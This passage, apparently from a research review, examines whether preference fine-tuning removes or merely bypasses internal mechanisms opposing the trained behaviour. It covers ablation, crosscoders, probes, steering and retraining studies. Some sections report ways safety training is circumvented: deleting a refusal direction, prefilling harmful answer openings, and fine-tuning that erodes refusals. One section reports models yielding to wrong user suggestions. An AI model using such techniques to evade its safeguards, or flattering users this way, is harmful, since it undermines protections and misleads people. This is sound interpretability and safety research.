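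*Copying Before Suppression* gives an example of this pattern in Pythia 160M, on a task of choosing between two names. Early in training, the model favoured the wrong name, with an average margin of −0.753. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the later mention of the repeated name with random numbers, the margin rose to +0.167. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the margin from +3.790 to −0.336. Both times the margin ended up close to zero, so the disruption helped early in training and hurt at the end. Using activations from a prompt with a different name had nearly the same effect as using random numbers, which indicates that disruption accounted for most of the change.

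DPO also moves margins upwards, so some of the eight layers that changed sign in Llama-3-8B may have appeared to oppose the preference before DPO only because the model was leaning the other way. For the same reason, the opposition that remained after DPO is more credible. The model's answers then contained the passage's answer 88.9% of the time, up from 59.4%, so disruption alone should mostly have lowered the margin and made layers look supportive, yet eight layers still had reliably negative effects.

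In a separate experiment, *Copying Before Suppression* uses a gentler method, mean ablation. It replaces the outputs of selected heads with their averages from prompts where no name repeats. The researchers chose the heads on one set of prompts, calculated the averages with different names and sentence templates, and measured the effect with a third set of names and templates. The margin rose in all four models, by 0.180 to 0.804. They also compared the right name with an unrelated third name, because the margin can rise when the wrong name becomes less likely relative to something irrelevant. On that stricter measure, the gain was clearly above zero in only two of the four models.

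#### When other components react

Self-repair also distorts the results. When GPT-2 small's name-copying heads are switched off, its backup heads copy the name instead and its copy-suppressing heads suppress it less, so ablation understates how much the name-copying heads contribute. McDougall and colleagues traced both effects to changes in how much the backup and copy-suppressing heads attend to the name.

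Opposing heads can also compensate for each other. GPT-2 small has copy-suppressing heads in layers 10 and 11. When the earlier head is off, the word it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted at the later head, which then suppresses it more. If the earlier head normally subtracts 2 from the margin, and the later head's subtraction rises from 0.5 to 1.5 when the earlier one is off, then switching off the earlier head raises the margin by only 1.

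| Heads switched off | Total opposition remaining | Rise in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| Earlier head | 1.5 | 1 |
| Later head | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 2.5 |

The individual effects are −1 and −0.5, which add up to only 60% of the opposition, so a scan that switches off one component at a time can miss the rest. If training changes only the later head, so that it subtracts 0.5 whether or not the earlier head is on, the earlier head's measured effect doubles from −1 to −2 even though its output stays the same. Some of the average change of 1.00 after DPO could have arisen this way, so a change in a layer's measured effect doesn't necessarily mean that the layer itself changed.

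#### Checkpoints that other groups trained

Zhang and colleagues compared released DPO checkpoints that others had trained, each with its own data and settings, so they can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from the effect of seeing many more examples of the task. Supervised training on the same preferred answers might change the layers' effects just as much. For ConFiQA, the "before" model was Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which had already had preference training for other purposes.

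These problems make it harder to attribute differences between the models to DPO, but they matter less for the finding that opposition persists. The tuned model follows the passage much more often than the original model does, yet some of its attention layers still work against following it.

### Steering at the opposing heads

If the maps identify components that matter to a preference, they should show where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues tested this by freezing the model and training small controllers that modify the outputs of selected heads, either by adding a fixed vector or by applying a simple linear function. They trained the controllers with a loss of the same form as DPO's. For ConFiQA, they chose four supporting and four opposing heads.

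Controllers with only 1,024 trained parameters, acting only while Llama-3-8B read the prompt, raised the share of its answers that contained the passage's answer from 59.4% to 82.5%, compared with 88.9% for DPO. This measure counts any mention of the answer, even a denial. A version that also acted while the model wrote scored 81.9%, but none of the model's answers exactly matched the expected one.

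To find out whether the choice of heads mattered, they compared the maps with three random selections and with heads chosen by linear probes.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Llama-3-8B, following a passage | Qwen2.5-14B, following a passage | GPT-J-6B, summaries | Qwen2.5-14B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (range of three) | 62.5–66.1% | 61.4–74.9% | 45.2–50.7% | 48.3–48.6% |
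| By linear probe | 85.6% | 75.2% | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| By effect when zeroed | 78.6% | 83.5% | 54.6% | 56.1% |

The maps beat every random selection on both tasks, which is decent evidence that the measured effects reflect something real about the heads. However, probes, which don't measure opposition, did better in one case. The ConFiQA comparison also slightly favours the maps, or is at least harder to interpret, because the researchers trained the supporting and opposing heads as separate groups but trained all eight heads together for the other methods.

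Adding controllers to models already trained with DPO often improved them further. In GPT-J-6B, a judge model chose the model's summaries over human ones 68.6% of the time, up from 62.1%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 9.5). This doesn't show that the controllers worked by cancelling opposition that remained after DPO. They are trained towards the preference at every selected head, whatever that head did before, and a controller at an opposing head can add new support without changing the head's original output.

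### Opposition that improves predictions

The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small oppose the right answer on the name task, although the model had no preference training. McDougall and colleagues, who call them negative heads, sampled cases where one of these heads most improved the model's predictions. In 80% of those cases, the head was suppressing a word that earlier layers had predicted would be repeated. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

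They don't know why such heads form, but one of their theories is that the heads prevent overconfidence. If a model is choosing between two answers and one leads by 6 logits, the loss is about 0.002 when that answer is right and 6.002 when it is wrong. A head that cuts the lead to 4 raises the first loss to 0.018 and lowers the second to 4.018. This reduces the average loss unless the leading answer is right more than 99.2% of the time.

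Some measurements fit this theory. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated and overconfident, while the negative heads spread them out. McDougall and colleagues caution that this spreading might be a side effect. They also suggest that negative heads may form to restrain earlier heads that copy words too readily, and they propose checking whether the two kinds of head develop at the same time.

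*Copying Before Suppression* reports that early in training, the Pythia models prefer the repeated name even though it is wrong. In the 160M model, accuracy in choosing between the two names falls to 31.7%, even though loss on ordinary text improves from 3.73 to 2.68 over the surrounding period. When accuracy is lowest, a set of copying heads is already active, but the head that will eventually suppress the repeated name directs less than 1% of its attention to that name's later mention. Suppression develops afterwards, as accuracy recovers. We'd expect this order if suppression forms to correct copying, though it doesn't rule out a role in calibration.

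The researchers then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left all other weights unchanged, including those of the copying heads. This change recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement in the margin that training would eventually produce, depending on the model. Outweighing an opposing mechanism can therefore account for a large part of a behavioural change, at least in this small task and in ordinary pretraining.

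If some of the opposition that survives DPO is hedging of this kind, that part isn't a remnant of the rejected behaviour. A hedging component should oppose whichever answer the model favours, so on ConFiQA it would oppose the passage's answer when the model favours that answer and support it when the model favours the memorised one. The 23 layers with frequent effects in both directions fit this prediction, but they also fit many other explanations. Zhang and colleagues could test for hedging by splitting their inputs according to which answer the model favours.

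Hedging should also grow when DPO widens the lead of the preferred answer, as long as the hedging heads don't change. The rise in two-directional heads in LION-Llama-3-8B fits this prediction, but a general increase in scale would explain it equally well. The head in layer 17 looks less like a hedging head. Most of the model's normal answers in the ten reversals were factually correct, so this head may help the model use its factual knowledge. The label "opposing" covers both kinds of component, and they could respond quite differently to preference training.

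### An opposing head in refusal training

The clearest figures for a weaker opposing component come from a comparison of three training methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on answers that include written reasoning, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT.

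They measured each component by patching. On a harmful prompt, they replaced the component's output with the one it produces on a harmless prompt, and expressed the resulting change in refusal as a share of the difference between the two prompts. A negative value means the replacement made refusal more likely, so the component's own output was holding refusal back. In Llama, one head in layer 30 had a value of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. Attack success on a standard set of harmful requests and jailbreaks fell in the same order, from 34.3% after SFT to 6.7% after SFT with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

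The change from −0.33 to −0.15 could equally mean that the head weakened or that other components now outweigh it, because each value is a share of a total that may also have changed. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 logits in the SFT model and by 22 in the ORPO model. The head would then oppose refusal by 3.3 logits in both models. A larger total after ORPO is plausible because that model refuses much more reliably. Reporting the effect in logits would show whether the head weakened.

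The study also did not measure this head in the base model. If the base value was close to −0.33, ORPO reduced the opposition, but if it was close to zero, both methods created opposition and SFT created more. The training data, as well as the loss, could have produced the difference between the methods. SFT used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless instructions, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built around a safety dataset.

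Nguyen and colleagues tried to confirm the head's role by adding a refusal vector to its output in the SFT model. At high strength, the model kept repeating the word "I". In one example, it only repeated the question even at a strength of zero, where the intervention should have changed nothing, so the set-up itself was disturbing the model.

The pattern doesn't hold in the other two models. In Gemma, every tested component supported refusal after both SFT and ORPO. In Qwen, the strongest opposition appeared after SFT with reasoning, where the MLP in layer 31 had a value of −0.36. The team examined components only in the five layers with the largest effects on refusal, so it could have missed opposing components elsewhere.

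## Comparing internal representations

Ablation measures how much a component affects the preference margin, but not what information it uses. To study that, researchers compare activations before and after training to see which concepts the model still represents. If a concept behind the rejected response disappeared from the activations, that would look like removal. However, the tools used to detect such losses can falsely indicate them, and a concept that is still detectable may no longer affect the output.

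### Sorting activations into features

A single number in a residual stream activation rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each item, called a feature or latent, has a fixed direction *d*. Its strength *f* depends on the text and is usually zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once. These features are often interpretable, such as one that is active on requests for harmful instructions.

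Researchers could train one SAE on each model and compare the dictionaries, but two SAEs can split even the same activations differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a test with several kinds of SAE and a shared pool of activations. Among the sparse kinds, the directions that reinforcement learning amplified most had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with their closest match in another dictionary, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

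A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single set of strengths from their activations. It then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own version of every direction. The lengths of a feature's two directions give a ratio,

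ratio = ½ × (1 + (tuned length − base length) / the longer of the two),

which is 0 for a feature that only the original model uses and 1 for a feature that only the tuned model uses. The angle between the two directions shows whether the feature has rotated. The lengths below are invented.

| Type of feature | Length before training | Length after training | Ratio | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
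| Shared | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Aligned |
| Attenuated | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Aligned |
| Amplified | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Aligned |
| Base-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | No second direction to compare |
| Tuned-only | 0 | 1 | 1 | No second direction to compare |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Far apart |

A bypassed feature can look base-only, as if it had been removed, or attenuated, as if it had been weakened, because the crosscoder uses the same feature strengths for both models. Suppose a feature fires fully on 100 passages before fine-tuning and on only 30 of them afterwards. If the crosscoder gives it the same strength on all 100 passages, the best-fitting direction for the tuned model has 30% of the original length. The feature then seems attenuated everywhere, although it still has its full effect on 30 passages. If the crosscoder's data included none of those 30, the feature would seem to be gone.

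Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Some of the base-only features represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, so they are plausible candidates for opposing mechanisms that fine-tuning removed. But Lindsey and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features. A few thousand shared features had directions with little or negative correlation between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

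### How a crosscoder can invent a missing feature

Early crosscoders had an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss each feature's strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this penalty can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both models have it.

Shrinkage is one way a weakened feature can look removed in a crosscoder. The penalty shortens every direction, so a direction that was already short can fall to zero. If the penalty takes 0.2 off each length, a concept whose direction has a length of 1 before preference training and 0.15 afterwards ends up with lengths of 0.8 and 0. Minder and colleagues studied features that seemed to be new in the tuned model, but the penalty applies equally to both models, so the same error should affect features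 that seem to be lost.

The other way is decoupling, where the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation. A base-only feature and a tuned-only feature that always activate together add the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of these exclusive features, one from each model, with a cosine similarity of 1 between their directions.

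These errors were common in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An L1 crosscoder classed 3,176 features as chat-only. Finding the multiple of each feature that best fitted the base model's activations showed that most were present in the base model as well. A crosscoder that kept a limited number of the most active features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided these errors.

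Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from the better crosscoder, added some of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over full responses, so the dictionary does not capture much of what chat training changed.

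This is much better evidence than a count of features, but it concerns what training added. The features that matter for removal are those found only in the base model, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. They also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't be able to distinguish a lost feature from one that still exists but fires on different text.

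Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suggest in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features that seem lost after fine-tuning may have counterparts in the tuned model. Their crosscoders consistently found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. In a simulation, features that fired in both models at once only some of the time were split into separate features, each exclusive to one model. The researchers offer this as a partial explanation and haven't confirmed it in real models. Still, finding a feature only in the base model is poor evidence that fine-tuning removed it until someone has looked for a counterpart in the tuned model.

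Crosscoder studies of other kinds of training mostly find that reinforcement learning adjusts existing features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fits one crosscoder to three versions of a Qwen model: the base, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features strongly tied to the tuned model, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses one fixed SAE throughout and finds that training suppressed features in a maths model that fire when text breaks down into malformed characters, stray code or endless blank lines. These features plausibly oppose good answers, but their lower activity is as consistent with weakening or bypassing as with removal.

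### Six preference methods on three models

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha and colleagues used probes, SAEs and crosscoders to study preference training. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a large public set of rated responses.

They then fitted a new linear probe at every layer of every model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, using 10,000 pairs. The table gives the held-out accuracy at each model's best layer.

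| Model | Before training | PPO | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of response easier to separate in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO reduced accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

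Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to explain the declines and report that every method preserved most of the base model's features. DPO rotated many of the shared features, and ORPO attenuated them. In all 18 combinations of model and method, the SAE feature with the highest average activation before training still had the highest afterwards. These results don't look like wholesale removal, although the persistence of one dominant feature is weak evidence about the smaller ones that might oppose a preference.

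The probe scores also don't track behaviour. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to conversational questions out of 10, DPO raised Llama's score only from 6.33 to 6.45, while ORPO lowered it to 2.12. Yet the two probe scores fell by similar amounts, 4.1 and 5.8 points. ORPO's weakened features may therefore reflect general damage to the model. ORPO also used ten times DPO's learning rate, so the difference between them isn't due only to their training objectives.

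The feature analysis has further problems, especially for Llama.

- The SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens, which is very little for learning thousands of features. For comparison, Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens just to check theirs.
- Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoders' features were dead, meaning that they never fired. The dictionaries had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so the one for DPO on Llama had 24,576, of which only about 1,100 were in use.
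- The researchers required a crosscoder to explain at least 75% of the variation in both models' activations. On Llama, the crosscoders for PPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO all missed this standard, though PPO and SimPO missed it narrowly.
- On Llama, the DPO crosscoder covered layers 12–14 and the ORPO one covered layers 24–26. Rotation in one and attenuation in the other could partly reflect depth.
- The cut-off for a tuned-only feature was 0.50 in 17 of the 18 runs but 0.78 for ORPO on Llama. If the ratio has its usual meaning, 0.50 describes a feature of equal strength in both models, so a tiny increase would be enough to make it count as new.

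The Qwen results are easier to compare because the DPO and ORPO crosscoders covered the same layers and met the 75% standard. Even this evidence is correlational. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and didn't ablate or patch any component, so it doesn't show that rotation or attenuation changed what the models write.

### Why a probe can't settle the question

A probe that separates preferred from rejected responses measures how well the model's activations distinguish texts it reads, not which text it would write. KTO's 95.8% on Llama doesn't mean the model has lost the features of rejected responses. The model may well represent them more distinctly than before, since recognising a bad response helps in avoiding it.

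A model can also contain information that doesn't influence its output. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones at choosing which software tool to call. The smallest base model, with 270 million parameters, had more tool-specific SAE features than its tuned counterpart, but steering it towards a different tool was ineffective, so comparing feature counts alone would have been misleading.

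A fall in a probe's accuracy is also ambiguous. If training rotates the whole activation space, a probe trained on the old model will fail on the new one even though all the information is still there. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* gives an extreme example with models trained from different random seeds. An SAE from one model reconstructed another's activations worse than it reconstructed random noise, until the author rotated those activations to match the first model's.

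Sinha and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model, and a new probe can learn the rotated direction. Rotating the entire space therefore wouldn't have lowered the probes' scores, but rotating some features relative to others could have. Suppose two kinds of response differ by 2 units along a direction where the random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe classifies 84% of responses correctly. If the difference keeps its size but turns 60 degrees towards a direction where the standard deviation is 3, the best new probe classifies only 72% correctly, because the difference now overlaps with noisier information. Such a drop is compatible with the rotation that Sinha and colleagues report for DPO and doesn't require any feature to disappear.

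### Whether old directions still work

To test more than whether a direction can be read from the activations, researchers can take the direction from the original model, add it to the tuned model's activations and check whether it has the same effect as before. If it does, the later layers still respond to it. Because researchers add the direction themselves, the test can reveal a mechanism that training has bypassed, but it doesn't show that the tuned model produces the direction on its own.

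*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to directions for truthfulness and refusal. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a separate version that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The truthfulness direction was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

This direction was almost unchanged in the Instruct model. On statements about which country a city is in, a probe from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. The base direction also worked for steering, in which Du and colleagues added or subtracted a direction to flip the model's verdict on a statement. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the base direction scored 0.90 in the Instruct model for the city statements, compared with 0.88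 for the model's own direction. Across six datasets, the scores for the base and Instruct directions differed by at most 0.04.

Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the activations to prevent refusals and added it to cause them.

| Direction applied to the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after deleting it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
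|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the old one has limited use afterwards. That is fair for the Instruct model but less clear for the SFT model. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model itself. Deleting that direction from the SFT model had no effect, but even deleting the SFT model's own direction only lowered refusals from 99% to 79%. It would also be wrong to attribute the difference between the SFT and Instruct models to preference training, because Meta didn't build its Instruct model from this SFT model.

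The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and deleting its refusal direction lowered that only to 17%. So the direction's failure in the Instruct model may mean that training built a new mechanism for refusal, in which case the failure is weak evidence about what happened to the old one.

Du and colleagues also patched activations between base and tuned models as the models judged factual statements. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned models, but activations from the tuned models often failed in the base model. Training seems to have added new representations of facts while leaving the mechanisms for the old ones in place. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors trained on a base model kept 94% of their benefit in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B,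 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors trained on the tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 38% of their benefit in the base model.

A behaviour that training strengthens can already have a trigger in the base model. Gupta and colleagues studied models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion, and recorded how eight turns of ordinary dialogue changed the base model's activations. Adding that change on its own raised the rate of giving in from 18% to between 53% and 62%, depending on the layer. This required no weights from the tuned model, so the base model must already have had much of the mechanism for giving in.

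An old direction may fail because of a flaw in the method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares directions calculated from activations with small trained shifts, using nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained shifts scored 0.68 on average and the best calculated directions 0.17, so a calculated direction often fails to elicit a behaviour that the model can produce. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions and found that many lost much of their effect, even within the same model, when the task changed to summarising or writing emails.

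These steering tests show that many of the original model's internal mechanisms still work after training, but they cover truthfulness and mathematical skill, which post-training usually encourages. Evidence about opposing mechanisms would have to come from a direction that produces the rejected behaviour. If a vector trained on the original model to produce that behaviour still worked after DPO, the later layers could still turn it into the rejected response. If it failed but a new vector trained on the tuned model worked just as easily, rotation would be a better explanation than removal.

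## Whether learned preferences survive further training

If the computation behind a rejected response survives preference fine-tuning, later training should restore that response faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Several attention layers in Llama-3-8B still opposed the preference after DPO, and a small edit restored GPT-2 medium's toxicity, which gives some reason to expect survival. Learned preferences can also be fragile, since later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can erode a model's safety training. Neither fact shows that surviving opposing mechanisms cause this fragility.

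The argument holds only if part of the old mechanism is still usable, retraining can reuse it, and nothing else would bring the behaviour back equally fast. The last condition is the hardest to check. If a behaviour returns after 100 steps of retraining, the model may have kept the mechanism, or perhaps any model of that size could learn the behaviour in 100 steps. To find out which, researchers need to give the same retraining to a control model that never had the behaviour but is otherwise as similar as possible.

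### How much a neuron has to relearn

The opposing neuron from the earlier example shows why surviving mechanisms should make the old behaviour easier to restore. Its coefficient is 1.5 and its value vector pushes against the preferred response by 2 per unit, for a total of 3. If later training steadily rewards the old behaviour, each step of plain gradient descent raises the coefficient in proportion to the value vector's push, and the push in proportion to the coefficient. The table shows how many steps it takes for the total to return to 3 if each quantity grows by 1% of the other at every step.

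| State before retraining | Coefficient | Value's push per unit | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 1.5 | 0.67 | About 50 |
| Bypassed | 0 | 2 | About 60 |
| Value erased, key intact | 1.5 | 0 | About 85 |
| Never learned | 0.01 | 0.01 | Over 500 |

The never-learned neuron is slow because its value gets almost no gradient while the neuron hardly fires, and its key gets almost no gradient while the value has no effect. The neuron with the erased value has no opposing effect on any input, so it counts as removed. More surprisingly, it recovers nearly as fast as the bypassed neuron, because its key still responds to the right contexts. Fast recovery therefore shows that something useful survived, but this need not be the opposing effect.

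A model that never had the behaviour might also contain such a key, learned for some other purpose. It would then also need about 85 steps, and most of the expected difference from the control would disappear.

The figures are based on the assumptions that the coefficient equals the match between the stream and the key, and that the reward for the old behaviour does not decrease. But a GELU neuron whose match is far below zero gets almost no gradient, so reversing a bypass could take longer than shown in the table.

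### Bringing back a skill after fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test, which they call reverse fine-tuning, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned a model away from a task, trained it on the original task again, and counted the steps it needed.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained small transformers to count particular letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could succeed by counting the a's and adding one. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the researchers retrained the models to count a's. Models that had often practised counting b's during pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had hardly ever done so took about 3,000. Even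 the slower models needed about a third fewer steps than a control model that had learned to count b's and was learning to count a's for the first time. The control took 4,500 steps and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates.

When the same models had been fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made them better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. This suggests that the old skill returned because fine-tuning had left it in place and added a small override on top of it.

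A second set of experiments used models that write short stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a twist. Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three methods and two learning rates, and then retrained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a control model whose pre-training data contained no twists.

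This comparison is weaker than it looks because four of the six models were still writing twists in 31–69% of their stories before the retraining began. The other two started at 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps they reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is two stories.

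The losses are more convincing. The fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the controls never reached. Linear probes could also still detect twists from the fine-tuned models' activations, with the model that had never seen a twist as the baseline. At the lower learning rate, none of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of this information.

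These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning can hide a skill without deleting it. But the models were small, and the fine-tuning was not preference training. The experiments also tested a skill, writing a twist, whereas a preference usually concerns which of several skills a model uses.

### Reversion towards the pre-trained model

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) theorise that fine-tuned models should revert because the pre-training dataset is much larger than the one used to train the desired behaviour. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits. They then consider one model that has to compress a large dataset (pre-training), a small one (training towards desired behaviour) and a new one. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses both old ones less well, and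 the theory implies that the deterioration on each is inversely proportional to its size.

Ji and colleagues compare the effect of further training to a force pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weaker spring further. If a model were pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens and then trained towards desired behaviour on 20 million, its fit to the smaller dataset would deteriorate 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the larger one.

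However, the theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, whereas developers train models in stages, with the desired behaviour taught near the end. It also assumes a particular distribution of text, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. The theorem is also hard to apply to DPO, which compares responses rather than compressing a dataset.

The spring comparison can also mislead, because a surviving mechanism exerts no force on the weights, which change only in response to the new training data. If that data is unrelated to the preference, an opposing component could stay in the model indefinitely without weakening the preference.

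#### Whether undoing is easier than doing

Ji and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning is easier to reverse than to carry out. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from just 0.0002 to 0.096.

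A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that two models are closer, because the expected loss on another model's answers is the divergence between the models plus the entropy (unpredictability) of those answers. If the earlier checkpoint gives more predictable answers, training towards it will show a lower loss even when the divergence is the same in both directions. The comparison also uses only checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly test whether a model returns to its pre-trained state.

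#### Faster falls from higher scores

The second experiment trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B towards positive film reviews or safe answers, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them in the opposite direction on 100 to 2,000 examples. Models with more initial training began the reverse training with better scores, but lost them faster and ended up with worse ones. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off.

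A higher starting point explains part of this. If two models score 0.9 and 0.7, and the same retraining takes each of them halfway to 0.2, the first loses 0.35 and the second loses 0.25. But this can't explain why the models that started higher finished lower. Ji and colleagues attribute that to the pre-trained distribution. Another possibility is that longer training on one format made these models quicker to learn from new examples in the same format, whatever the examples taught.

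Reversion was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The theory predicts the effect of more pre-training, but not the effect of model size. Larger models often need fewer examples to learn something new, so they might pick up an unwanted style faster even if they had never had it before. The main experiments have no control that could rule this out, and one would be hard to build because any large collection of web text contains negative reviews and unsafe advice.

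*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It finds that reversion comes mostly from examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the new targets. This finding could help developers choose safer data for later training. However, it provides little evidence about surviving mechanisms, because examples with large gradients change a model more regardless of their content.

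### Refusals that depend on their first few words

A preference can also be fragile because training changed only a small part of each response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could have a large effect just by making the opening more likely.

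Fine-tuning seems to have worked in large part by changing how the models begin their answers. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed most at the first few tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 57.0%. The computation that continues a harmful answer was still there, but the model normally began with a refusal and never reached it. In a sense, the refusal bypassed that computation, though from one token to the next instead of between layers.

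Qi and colleagues think the training data is responsible. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what should follow one.

DPO trains on whole rejected responses, but its loss uses only their total log-probability, so one large drop at the first token can produce the same gain as small drops throughout. In practice, its effect seems to extend beyond the first token. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that introduced the training data in stages. The staged version also made the models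 more robust to prompts that supply a harmful opening. How strongly DPO suppresses later tokens therefore depends on how developers run it, but these results don't show whether stronger suppression lasts longer under further training.

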